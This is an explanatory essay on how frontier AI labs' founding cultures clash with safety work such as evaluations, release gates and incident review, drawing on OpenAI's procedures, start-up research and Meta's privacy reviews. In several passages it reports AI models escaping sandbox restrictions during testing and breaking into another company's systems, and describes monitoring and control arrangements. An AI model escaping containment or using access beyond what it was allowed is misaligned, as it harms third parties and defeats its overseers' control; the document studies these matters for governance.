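# How AI labs' founding cultures conflict with safety work

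## What safety work asks of a lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A lab's founding culture is the working habits, hiring criteria and ways of making decisions that it adopted in its first years. At these labs, that culture gave small groups of researchers and engineers a lot of freedom. The labs now also do safety work. They test models for dangerous abilities, hold some models back, and investigate failures. Much of this work depends on people outside the team that built the model, and it takes time that the team had planned to spend on other things.

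The conflict is plainest just before a launch. A small team that wants to show its finished model at next week's conference must wait for reviewers who do not report to the team's manager and cannot promise a date. OpenAI faced this problem publicly in late September 2026, when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The news came one day before the company's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

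### Three norms and three practices

Autonomy means that researchers and small teams can choose their own problems and methods without waiting for approval. Shipping speed means releasing a working system quickly and improving it while people use it. Local ownership means that the team building a system also decides how to test, launch and repair it.

There are good reasons for all of these. Autonomy attracts able researchers and gives unlikely ideas a trial, and local ownership leaves decisions with the people who know the system best. OpenAI defends speed on safety grounds. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving safeguards based on what use reveals. It argues that if capability grows gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that some threats only show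 up in real use. On this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The argument is weaker when a new model brings a jump in ability, because its predecessor's record is then a poorer guide. OpenAI grants that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Safety work introduces different practices. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, run before or after release. A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body approves. Incident review means detecting, escalating and investigating a failure, then changing practice because of it.

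An evaluation takes up the launch team's time, and a worrying result usually calls for more tests, which pushes back the end date. At a gate, someone outside the team makes the final decision. Incident review lets outsiders read the team's logs and question decisions the team thought were its own to make. OpenAI also concedes that safety is often harder to measure, and so harder to optimize, than a capability such as solving math problems. In a dispute over a launch, the team can point to a benchmark score and a date, while the reviewer may have only a doubt and a request for two more weeks.

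### One model from training to release

OpenAI's published procedures let a reader follow a model through the company. Other labs use different names and bodies, but the main parts recur. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, covers evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, oversight of whether a company keeps to its policy, and conditions for halting development.

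During training, the research team running the job holds most of the information, including the logs and intermediate versions of the model, and is the first to see odd behavior. Under local ownership, it would also decide whether to continue. OpenAI has been moving that decision outside the team. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This requirement would apply long before anyone discusses a launch. OpenAI presented these as early guidelines and was still writing the framework to codify them.

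Monitoring alerts provide a faster check. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious ones now page the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They therefore have to pause if they are unsure, whereas a team left to itself would probably keep going until somebody proved there was a problem. OpenAI did not say which team decides if the three disagree.

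The next stage is use by the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The research team therefore has to give the reviewers both the model and what it knows about the model's misbehavior before they permit internal use. After that, knowledge of how the model behaves is spread among employees in many departments, and the people preparing the public release need to hear about the alerts those employees' use sets off.

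Testing for release follows the company's safety framework, the published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Its concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level it needs them during development too. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching those critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

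At this step the evaluators gather the decisive information, but they depend on the builders to get it. They need a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a refusal would hide an ability, and the best available tools for drawing out its abilities. Every model in scope goes through automated tests with scores fixed in advance. If the results are unclear, evaluators can add "deep dives," such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. Even then, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

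OpenAI expanded its monitoring of the Astra line of models more than three weeks before it confirmed the risk. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold for critical capabilities, the first to do so. A team that controlled its own launch would have had strong reason to wait for that finding before adding safeguards.

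Approval depends on decision rights, the formal rules for who may start, stop, approve or resume an activity. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. This separation of evaluation from decision-making dates back to the company's original framework, which assigned a team to "run evaluations, and synthesize reports" to inform the company's decisions, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

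Testers inform decision-makers mostly through written reports. One report covers the model's capabilities. Another maps each route to severe harm onto the safeguards against it, estimates the remaining risk and lists the known limits of the evidence. The person who signs off has usually not run the tests, so a caveat left out of the summary does not inform the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also requires staff to document why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that judgment. Whoever monitors the model after release can then watch for those conditions.

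When the lab releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident after release. Response teams investigate and can act to contain the problem, but they also have to report their findings to the evaluators whose tests missed it and to the people who accepted the risk. The launch team may be busy with the next model by then. For models under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can oblige the company to reassess the risk and update its report.

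### What one team cannot do alone

The people who build a system could keep doing some of this work themselves. They know the system and can easily test it every day, and a reviewer who ignores them will miss things. Other parts of the work have to be done outside the team, however careful its members are.

Some security work has to be done by the whole lab, partly because its teams share infrastructure. In July 2026 OpenAI models got past technical restrictions during internal tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused some kinds of work across its research clusters and reviewed them one by one to decide what could resume. No single project team could have rebuilt a network that every team used, and a team with its own budget and deadline would have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others.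 OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and it acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work.

Specialists are also scarce. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to successive versions of the model over several months. A lab cannot put a virologist, a security researcher and a speaker of every major language on each team, so teams have to share these specialists and wait for their time. Failures can require a similar mix of expertise. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that recognizing and responding to such behavior can take expertise in alignment (making a model behave as intended), safety,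 security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior).

Safety work also requires independent review. People who have spent months on a model share assumptions about it, and a delay affects them directly, while the harm from a bad release falls mostly on strangers. This can bias their judgment even if they act in good faith. A separate reviewer helps only if that person is actually independent, and a colleague with stock in the same company is only partly so. OpenAI provides for outside evaluators and independent expert opinions, but leaves much of the decision to use them to itself. Its advisory group "may opt" to ask for an opinion, and third parties test a model if the company deems it warranted.

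Finally, there are some harms that no one person can spot alone. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, better than tests before release do. Each request in a campaign may look like ordinary copywriting, and only someone who can compare many accounts will see the pattern. Similarly, one group inside a lab can see a strange log entry while another sees an outage, and neither has reason to contact the other.

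### How to read the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these conflicts comes from people with a stake in them, and different kinds of evidence can establish different things.

A safety framework sets out what a company has committed to do, but it is poor evidence of what staff did on a particular day. Small words in it can also change how much the company has committed to. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company "may" conduct a retrospective after an incident "if needed."

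A lab's own incident report is a better source on what happened, because the company has the logs, and it is most credible where it admits something unflattering. OpenAI conceded in its Hugging Face report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI also chose the report's scope, concentrating on technical lessons and keeping its review of how staff respond to such incidents separate. As a result, the plan for changing incident response fills parts of two pages out of 38.

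Reporters can sometimes supply the reason that an official text leaves out. In August 2026, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) includes a blunter account from the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated it. His account is compatible with the official explanation, which does not identify that mistake.

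Pachocki spoke under his own name. When a source is anonymous, the reader cannot tell what position the person held, what they saw directly or what they wanted from the story, and has to trust that an editor could. Such sources are most useful for specific facts that somebody can later confirm, and least useful for other people's motives. A company's denial needs the same care. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team assessing catastrophic risks. A spokesperson replied that the company had "not disbanded" it and named the head of safety to whom the research leaders in each risk area reported, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The newspaper had described senior staff in existing teams taking over those areas. Much of the dispute is about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

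Resignation letters are signed, and their writers have often given up money or standing to send them, so they are strong evidence of what the writers believed. They are weaker evidence of what happened in meetings the writers did not attend. People who stay rarely publish their reasons, so a series of departures cannot show what the rest of the staff think.

Sworn testimony is the best source for narrow questions such as who knew, who approved and when, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and opposing lawyers can confront them with documents. But lawyers choose their questions to win a case. The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains allegations that a court has yet to test. For example, when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general cited at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reported.

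## How the labs' founding cultures formed and why early habits last

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group and published the first version of its safety framework eight years later, a year after it launched ChatGPT. Anthropic published its first such policy in 2023, within three years of its founding. Google DeepMind published its first in 2024, fourteen years after DeepMind was founded. By the time the companies introduced formal thresholds and release gates, their staff already had settled ways of working.

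### OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded the data company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and described it in an essay in July 2025. He compared the early company to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and wrote that OpenAI's scientists and tinkerers "happened to accidentally spawn the most viral consumer app in history." Willison's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), a programmer's notes on the essay, quotes the passage.

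When the engineer French-Owen asked about OpenAI's plan for the next quarter, he was told "this doesn't exist," according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* (2025). A few people would start building something, usually "without asking permission," and a team would form if the idea showed promise. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. The team then released it in seven weeks, and French-Owen worked most weekends and most nights until 11 or midnight.

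The lack of a roadmap suits invention, since the company can compare working prototypes before it commits to one. But reviewers cannot easily book scarce specialists in advance, and a project may be close to launch before anyone outside the team knows it needs a review.

Information also moved quickly but unevenly. Staff did nearly everything on Slack, a chat program, and French-Owen received about ten emails in his whole time there. For secrecy, the company split its chat into workspaces with different permissions. French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before anyone announced it internally.

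During French-Owen's year there, the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000, so about seven in ten of his colleagues had been there for less time than he had. Growth like that usually brings planning and formal controls. He thought it remarkable that such a large company still made decisions quickly and could change direction "on a dime."

He also thought that outsiders underrated OpenAI's safety work. He said that many people were building safety systems and that the company published too little of what they did. Most of the effort he saw went into "practical risks," including hate speech, self-harm, help with bioweapons, and prompt injection (hiding instructions to a model in the text it reads). He saw less work on risks he considered theoretical, such as AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves.

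French-Owen worked on products, so his account is good evidence that colleagues had these jobs and cared about them, but weaker evidence of how often their findings delayed a launch. The balance he describes does fit a company used to shipping products. Users complain about hate speech within hours, and a product team can fix it in the next release, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work. Users are much less likely to notice that a model is seeking power, so the people studying that problem have few user complaints to show their managers.

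### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2020. They left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety, according to Fortune. Several of them had worked on GPT-3 and brought the experience of building a leading model in a small group.

Friendship influenced who joined. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan said he had got bored after a long time in physics and "wanted to hang out with more of my friends." Amodei had shown him results from AI models until he agreed they were very general.

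Anthropic still presents trust as central to how it runs. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists values including "Do the simple thing that works" and a "race to the top" in which developers compete to build the safest systems, and the company calls itself a "high-trust, low-ego organization." Amodei has said that he can be "unfiltered" with employees because "we try to hire people that we trust" (Fortune, 2026). He spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on culture by his own estimate, according to Puresource News, and he addresses the whole company, then about 2,500 people, for an hour every two weeks.

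These are a chief executive's descriptions of his own company. They show how he tries to keep 2,500 people in agreement, but little about what happens when a safety reviewer and a launch team disagree. A reviewer at Anthropic can at least appeal to the company's founding purpose, and the founders also gave an outside trust a role in choosing the board. Amodei also sees "synergies" between safety and sales, since business customers value reliability. But a review depends on someone being willing to question colleagues' evidence, which may be harder when people trust those colleagues.

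### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's founders came largely from academic research. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010, after Hassabis and Legg met as researchers at University College London. They recruited heavily from universities, and their scientists published in journals such as *Nature*. When their program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, no customers were waiting to use it. Researchers had a lot of freedom, as at OpenAI, but they could delay a paper by another month, which is often not possible with a product.

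Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and ran it alongside Google Brain, an AI group that had started inside the company in 2011 and worked more closely with Google's products. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged the two under Hassabis. The new unit, Google DeepMind, had to combine the habits of a research institute with those of a product company while trying to catch up with OpenAI.

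Meta's engineering culture is older than its AI work. Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's engineers to "move fast and break things," and in a 2012 letter to investors he argued that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. Two years later he changed the slogan to "move fast with stable infrastructure." The original made sense for a website, where engineers could often reverse a bad change within hours. But Meta has let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of many of its AI models, and it cannot recall the copies, so the slogan is a poor fit for them. Meta's first AI research lab, which Yann LeCun set up in 2013, had a culture closer to a university department's, and the company has had to reconcile the two.

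A lab can also take on another company's early habits by hiring its people. French-Owen, in a passage Hasnain picked out in *Reflections on OpenAI*, described a large flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI. He thought OpenAI resembled early Meta, with its hugely popular app, immature infrastructure and "desire to move really quickly." The newcomers had rebuilt a version of TAO, one of Meta's data systems.

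At xAI the urgency came from Elon Musk. He set up the company in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It released its first chatbot, Grok, that November. xAI says that in 2024 it built a data center in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. Musk brought with him the management style of Tesla and SpaceX, where he was known for setting extreme deadlines and intervening in engineering decisions. Unlike at OpenAI, where a researcher could start a project without asking, at xAI Musk could speed up almost anything and presumably stop it just as quickly.

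### Why early habits persist

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that organizations tend to keep the structure that was usual when their industry took shape. Building firms, for example, still relied on craft workers and subcontractors, as builders had before the age of factories. He thought a structure might last because it was still the best way to do the work, because people with a stake in it defended it and came to think it right, or because no competitor was strong enough to displace it. Later researchers called the idea imprinting, after the way young geese attach to the first moving thing they see. Burton, who studied how founders choose an employment model, drew on Stinchcombe to argue that recruiting suitable people and organizing them well may matter as much to a new company's success as its strategy.

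Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) argued in *The Road Taken* that a young company's employment practices support one another. A company that spends heavily on training gains more from hiring carefully and discouraging people from leaving, and careful hiring in turn makes training more worthwhile. Employees also learn more easily what a company expects when all its practices follow the same principle. As a result, it is hard to change one practice without making others work less well.

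Suppose a lab hires people who want to choose their own problems, lets teams decide when to launch, and promotes those whose launches succeed. If it then adds a safety check that teams must pass before release, it still has employees who took the job partly for the freedom that the check reduces, and their next promotion may still depend on launching something. Even employees who care about safety may find the check a nuisance.

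Early choices also get built into the software, and once enough code depends on them, they last without anyone having to defend them. In another passage that Willison quotes, French-Owen wrote that after ChatGPT took off, OpenAI's engineers structured much of the code around chat messages and conversations, and that newcomers ignored those ideas at their own risk.

Competition, rather than founding culture, may explain why the labs move fast. If so, labs with different origins should have grown more alike once they faced the same rivals, and Google's merger of its two AI groups is some evidence that they did. But competition cannot explain everything French-Owen saw. OpenAI still had no quarterly roadmap almost ten years after its founding, though a company can move fast with one. Competition probably explains much of the labs' speed, while founding culture explains more about who gets to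 make decisions.

### The Stanford study of start-ups

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley to find out whether founders' early ideas about managing people had lasting effects. In 1994 its researchers wrote to 250 firms from a list of 676 that were no more than ten years old and had more than ten employees. They approached another 126 firms over the next year, some of them very new, and 173 firms took part in total. The typical firm was six years old, and the sample included makers of software, computers, network equipment, chips and medical devices. The analysis of staff turnover in *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used the 101 firms with usable figures, which covered 327 periods of up to a year between 1991 and 1995.

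Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with an "organizational model or blueprint in mind." They asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. Two senior researchers then read the transcripts separately and classified the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how it would control their work, and what it would look for when hiring. The categories allowed 36 combinations, but the answers clustered around five.

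| Model | What keeps employees | How the firm controls work | What it hires for | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Peers and shared culture | Skills for the task | 34% |
| Commitment | Emotional ties to the company | Peers and shared culture | Fit with its values | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Professional autonomy | Long-term potential | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | Direct oversight by the boss | Skills for the task | 7% |
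| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Formal procedures | Skills for the task | 6% |

About 30% of founders described a mixture that fitted none of these models. When an answer was unclear, the researchers chose the options that make up the engineering model, which probably inflates its share. The 1996 paper, which covered the first 100 firms, had only four models, including a "factory" model that the later list omits.

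The Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* reports that nearly half of these companies left it to employees to shape the culture and handle personnel matters, and only 6.6% had the kind of personnel management found at ordinary companies. Baron and Hannan attributed this to engineers, who "loathed" formal management because it added costs and slowed decisions. Safety reviewers at AI labs can expect the same complaints.

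### What happened when companies changed

Founders' models often changed. By the time of the interviews, only 44% of firms had a chief executive whose blueprint matched the founder's on all three dimensions. The figure was 57% where a founder still ran the company and 23% where someone else did. Among the 94 firms with enough information on both the founder's and the chief executive's models, the number that were bureaucracies or close to it rose from 5 to 23.

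Changing the model went along with losing more staff. Baron and colleagues counted how many of the three dimensions had changed and compared the total with annual turnover, the percentage of employees who left in a year. They used the square root of turnover because a few firms had lost far more people than the rest. In its simplest form, their result was:

√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

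For a firm that had changed nothing, this predicts turnover of 2.594 squared, or about 7% a year. The prediction rises to about 11% with one change, 15% with two and 21% with three, so a complete change of model adds about 14 percentage points. (The article gives 3.92 points, but that is the square of 3 × 0.660. The difference in turnover is found by squaring the two predictions before subtracting.) The coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.660 to 0.644, when the researchers allowed for each firm's founding model, age, size, industry, funding and changes of chief executive.

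Turnover was especially high at firms that had replaced a star or commitment model with one that fit no category. Engineering firms seem to have become bureaucracies with less upheaval than star firms did, although only one star firm in this part of the analysis made that change.

Silicon Valley's employees disliked the arrival of bureaucracy. The most surprising result is that firms that had been bureaucracies from the start, and stayed that way, did not have significantly higher turnover than firms with any other stable model. Baron and colleagues speculate that the founders of these bureaucracies had expected growth and hired people who could cope with a more mature organization. Rules may do less damage when employees know about them before they accept the job. Most frontier labs did not give their early staff that warning, but they can still give it to every new recruit.

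The additional departures seem to have come mainly from the longest-serving employees, a pattern the researchers call "old guard disenchantment." Higher turnover also hurt later revenue growth. When long-serving employees leave, a company loses much of its knowledge of why its systems work as they do and what went wrong before.

The researchers called their findings "suggestive, not definitive," and the findings do not prove that changing a firm's model drives people out. The researchers could not date the changes, so some firms may have changed their model because people were already leaving. Founders were also recalling intentions that were several years old, and they may have adjusted their stories to fit the present. There is some reassurance that they had not, because their recollections predicted how much administration a firm had in the 1990s and the current chief executive's model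 did not.

Hannan, Baron and two colleagues also studied whether more than 150 of the start-ups survived, and published the results in 2006. According to Rigoglioso (2007), who summarized the work for Stanford's business school, firms that had altered the founder's model were three times more likely to fail than firms that had kept it, and their long-term stock valuations were nearly six times lower. Replacing the founder as chief executive did not significantly raise the risk of failure unless the firm also changed the founder's model.

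Financial trouble may explain some of that gap. Founders and chief executives told the researchers that investors sometimes pressed firms to adopt tighter controls, particularly when money was short, and a firm short of money is already more likely to fail. Hannan also described a dilemma for companies that succeed. Bureaucratic and autocratic models had the worst record among start-ups but work better as a company grows, and in his view moving to them from a star or commitment model "proves to be dangerous."

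### How far the findings apply to AI labs

"We make no claim that these basic model types are generic," Baron and colleagues wrote, and they would not extend them even to other groups of companies. The firms they studied differ from the AI labs most obviously in size. The median firm in the turnover study had about 40 employees at the start of a year, and the largest had around 1,700. OpenAI had more employees than any of them by the time French-Owen left.

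OpenAI had also grown in a way that the Stanford study hardly captures. At the sample's average annual turnover of 13%, 57% of a firm's original employees would still be there after four years. At OpenAI, the people who had joined before French-Owen fell to less than a third of the staff in about a year, mainly because the company hired so many others. Such rapid hiring could make change easier, since most employees have no long attachment to the old ways. But new recruits choose a company for its reputation, and a reputation for letting people build what they like can outlast the policy, which could make change harder. French-Owen's account favors the second possibility, since most of his colleagues were new and the old habits were still there, though he is only one witness describing one year.

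The survival figures are harder to apply to AI labs. A 1990s start-up that lost its best engineers could run out of money within months, but the leading labs have raised enormous sums. The more realistic danger for them is that experienced people will leave for a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. The Stanford data on retention are therefore more useful, and they give managers reasonable grounds for caution about new rules, because a lab that drives out its most experienced researchers could end up less safe as well as slower.

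Nobody can place the labs in the table with confidence, because the researchers based their classifications on founders' own answers in long interviews. Still, DeepMind's beginnings look like the star model, which was common among medical and research firms and which Baron and colleagues compare with academic science. Early Facebook was probably closest to the engineering model. Anthropic, which stresses trust and shared values, has much of the commitment model, and Musk's personal control of xAI somewhat resembles the autocracy model. OpenAI seems to combine the star and engineering models.

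Under the Stanford definitions, an engineering firm becomes a bureaucracy by changing only one dimension, replacing peer control with formal procedures. By the simple formula, about four more employees in every hundred would then leave each year. A star firm would have to change two dimensions and a commitment firm all three. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would lose the most by becoming a bureaucracy.

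That reading is probably too literal, because the study measured how companies managed people in general and did not cover the purpose of their rules. Many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they wanted a lab that would hold back a dangerous model. They may see a release gate as part of what the company promised, and might be more likely to leave if managers weakened it. An engineer who joined OpenAI because small teams could start a project without permission and launch it in seven weeks would have more reason to see the same gate as a broken promise.

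## Local ownership and harm that falls outside the team

An engineer who resents a release gate may care about safety as much as the reviewer who runs it. But under local ownership, the engineer's team weighs the costs and benefits that reach it, and much of the damage from a bad launch falls on people outside the team. Economists call such costs externalities. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the victim was another company.

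### When a team ships and the company should not

Suppose a launch brings a benefit b, and there is a probability p that it causes harm of size H. The expected harm is p × H, so the company should ship when:

b > p × H

The team bears only a share of that harm, s. This share includes its members' lost bonuses and ruined weekends, and also whatever concern they feel for strangers. The team therefore ships when:

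b > s × p × H

A launch with a benefit of 1 and a 2% chance of causing harm of 100 has an expected harm of 2. That is twice the benefit, so the company should hold the launch back. But a team that bears only 10% of the harm compares an expected harm of 0.2 with a benefit of 1, so it launches.

With these figures, the company should stop the launch if the chance of harm is above 1%, while the team would stop it only above 10%. If the team and an outside reviewer who uses the company's threshold both put the chance at 5%, they will still disagree about whether to launch. This can happen even if nobody on the team is reckless or bad at estimating risk. More testing will settle the disagreement only if it moves the estimate below 1% or above 10%.

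The example assumes that the team gets credit for the whole benefit. If the team got credit for only a tenth of the benefit, just as it bears only a tenth of the harm, it would compare 0.1 with 0.2 and hold the launch back, as the company would want. The problem arises because the credit for a launch usually goes to a few people while the harm is spread over many.

Experience may not correct the mistake. A team that makes ten launches, each with an independent 2% chance of harm, has an 82% chance of seeing no harm, and its members could reasonably conclude that their judgment is good. A company that makes fifty such launches has a 64% chance of causing harm at least once. Somebody who sees all fifty is much more likely to notice the pattern than any single team.

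If H includes harm to the public, the company as a whole also bears only part of it, through lost customers, fines and lawsuits. Moving a decision from the team to the chief executive therefore accounts for more of the harm, but not all of it.

There is a good case for local ownership, and the inequality helps show when it works. The people who built a system can often estimate p better than a reviewer who is new to it, and they can reduce H by repairing the system quickly. If fast repair cuts the harm in the example from 100 to 30, the expected harm falls to 0.6, and the launch is right for everyone. Research on software delivery gives this argument some support, since teams that release often also tend to recover quickly from failures.

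Outside reviewers have biased incentives too. A reviewer who will be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a successful launch has reason to block products that the company should ship. Delaying a launch also reduces the product's benefit to the company, and sometimes to users.

Local ownership therefore works best when the team finds out about harm quickly and can undo it, as with a broken button on a website. It works much worse when complaints go to another department or another company, or when the team releases model weights it cannot recall.

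### Rewards for what a company can count

How much a team feels the harm it causes depends partly on how its company pays and promotes people. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a stronger reward for the measurable work draws effort away from the rest.

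In a simple case with two tasks, where the employer cannot measure the second at all, the best bonus rate for the first is proportional to:

B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measurable task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasurable one. k is the amount of effort the employee takes away from the unmeasurable task for each extra unit of effort on the measurable one.

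Suppose an extra hour spent preparing a launch is worth 1 to a lab, an hour spent looking for unexpected dangers is worth 3, and each additional hour on the launch takes half an hour from the search. The net value of an additional launch hour is 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5, so the lab would lose by paying any bonus for launches, even though launches are valuable. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay a fixed salary when they could measure part of an employee's output. Their best-known example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

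The model applies even to employees who would willingly do some of both tasks without a bonus. A conscientious engineer may spend Fridays trying to break a new AI model, but stop when a promotion depends on shipping it by the end of the month. OpenAI has admitted that safety is harder to measure than capability, which suggests that this problem is severe at frontier labs.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested grouping tasks by how easily the employer can measure them, so that some people do the easily measured work and others do the rest. That is an argument for separate reviewers, who can look for dangers without losing a launch bonus.

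### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Around 2018, researchers began interviewing the people technology companies had hired to work on the ethics of their products. In *Owning Ethics*, an early study published in 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called these employees "ethics owners" and described three beliefs in Silicon Valley that shaped their work. One was that talented engineers could work out ethical questions for themselves. Companies also tended to treat ethics as a problem that a tool or checklist could solve, and to expect it not to hurt profits. The first belief is close to the reasoning behind local ownership.

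Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their companies acted mainly in response to bad press or other outside pressure. Some did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it under the usual performance measures. These accounts are close to what the multitask model predicts, although the study did not test the model.

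In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues drew on 25 interviews. The staff they spoke to struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organized around product launches, and to express their concerns in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganizations also cut them off from colleagues whose help they needed. As a result, people who raised a problem often took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalized groups.

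For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer, because they built one component and other people decided how to use it. An engineer like this may have a small s without ever having weighed the harm and dismissed it, because they see it as belonging to a later stage that somebody else handles.

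These studies are small, and people who agree to talk to a researcher about ethics at work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The studies are also dated, since all four came out before frontier labs began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Most of the interviewees worked on problems such as unfair or biased systems, not on catastrophic risks. Researchers would now need to ask whether a formal threshold gives a safety reviewer the authority that these employees lacked. Still, all four studies found that launches and metrics mattered, and Meta's recent history involves both.

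### How Meta gave decisions back to product teams

For years Meta gave reviewers outside the product team considerable power, partly because a regulator required it to. In 2012 the company reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its handling of personal information. The FTC later found that Meta had broken that agreement. In 2019 it fined the company $5 billion and required it to set up its current risk organization, under terms that last until 2039, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. The order made Meta bear more of the consequences of privacy failures, and Meta in turn took some decisions away from the teams that might cause those failures.

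In an NPR investigation, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) described how Meta used to review new features. Reviewers considered whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. A product team could not send an update to billions of people until the reviewers approved it, and executives came to think that this slowed the company too much.

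In February 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an internal Meta post that reduced the privacy teams' authority to delay launches. Product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March that the company was "empowering product teams."

By late May the new process was well under way, and internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained set a goal of automating up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identified the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launching, the team had to verify that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of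 risk, but no longer by default. The product team would decide whether to have a manual review.

The product team therefore described its own project, chose whether to involve a human reviewer, and confirmed that it had done what the system required. A team that would bear only part of the possible harm could underestimate that harm at each step without lying. For example, it might leave a question about teenagers blank because the feature was meant for adults, though teenagers would use it too.

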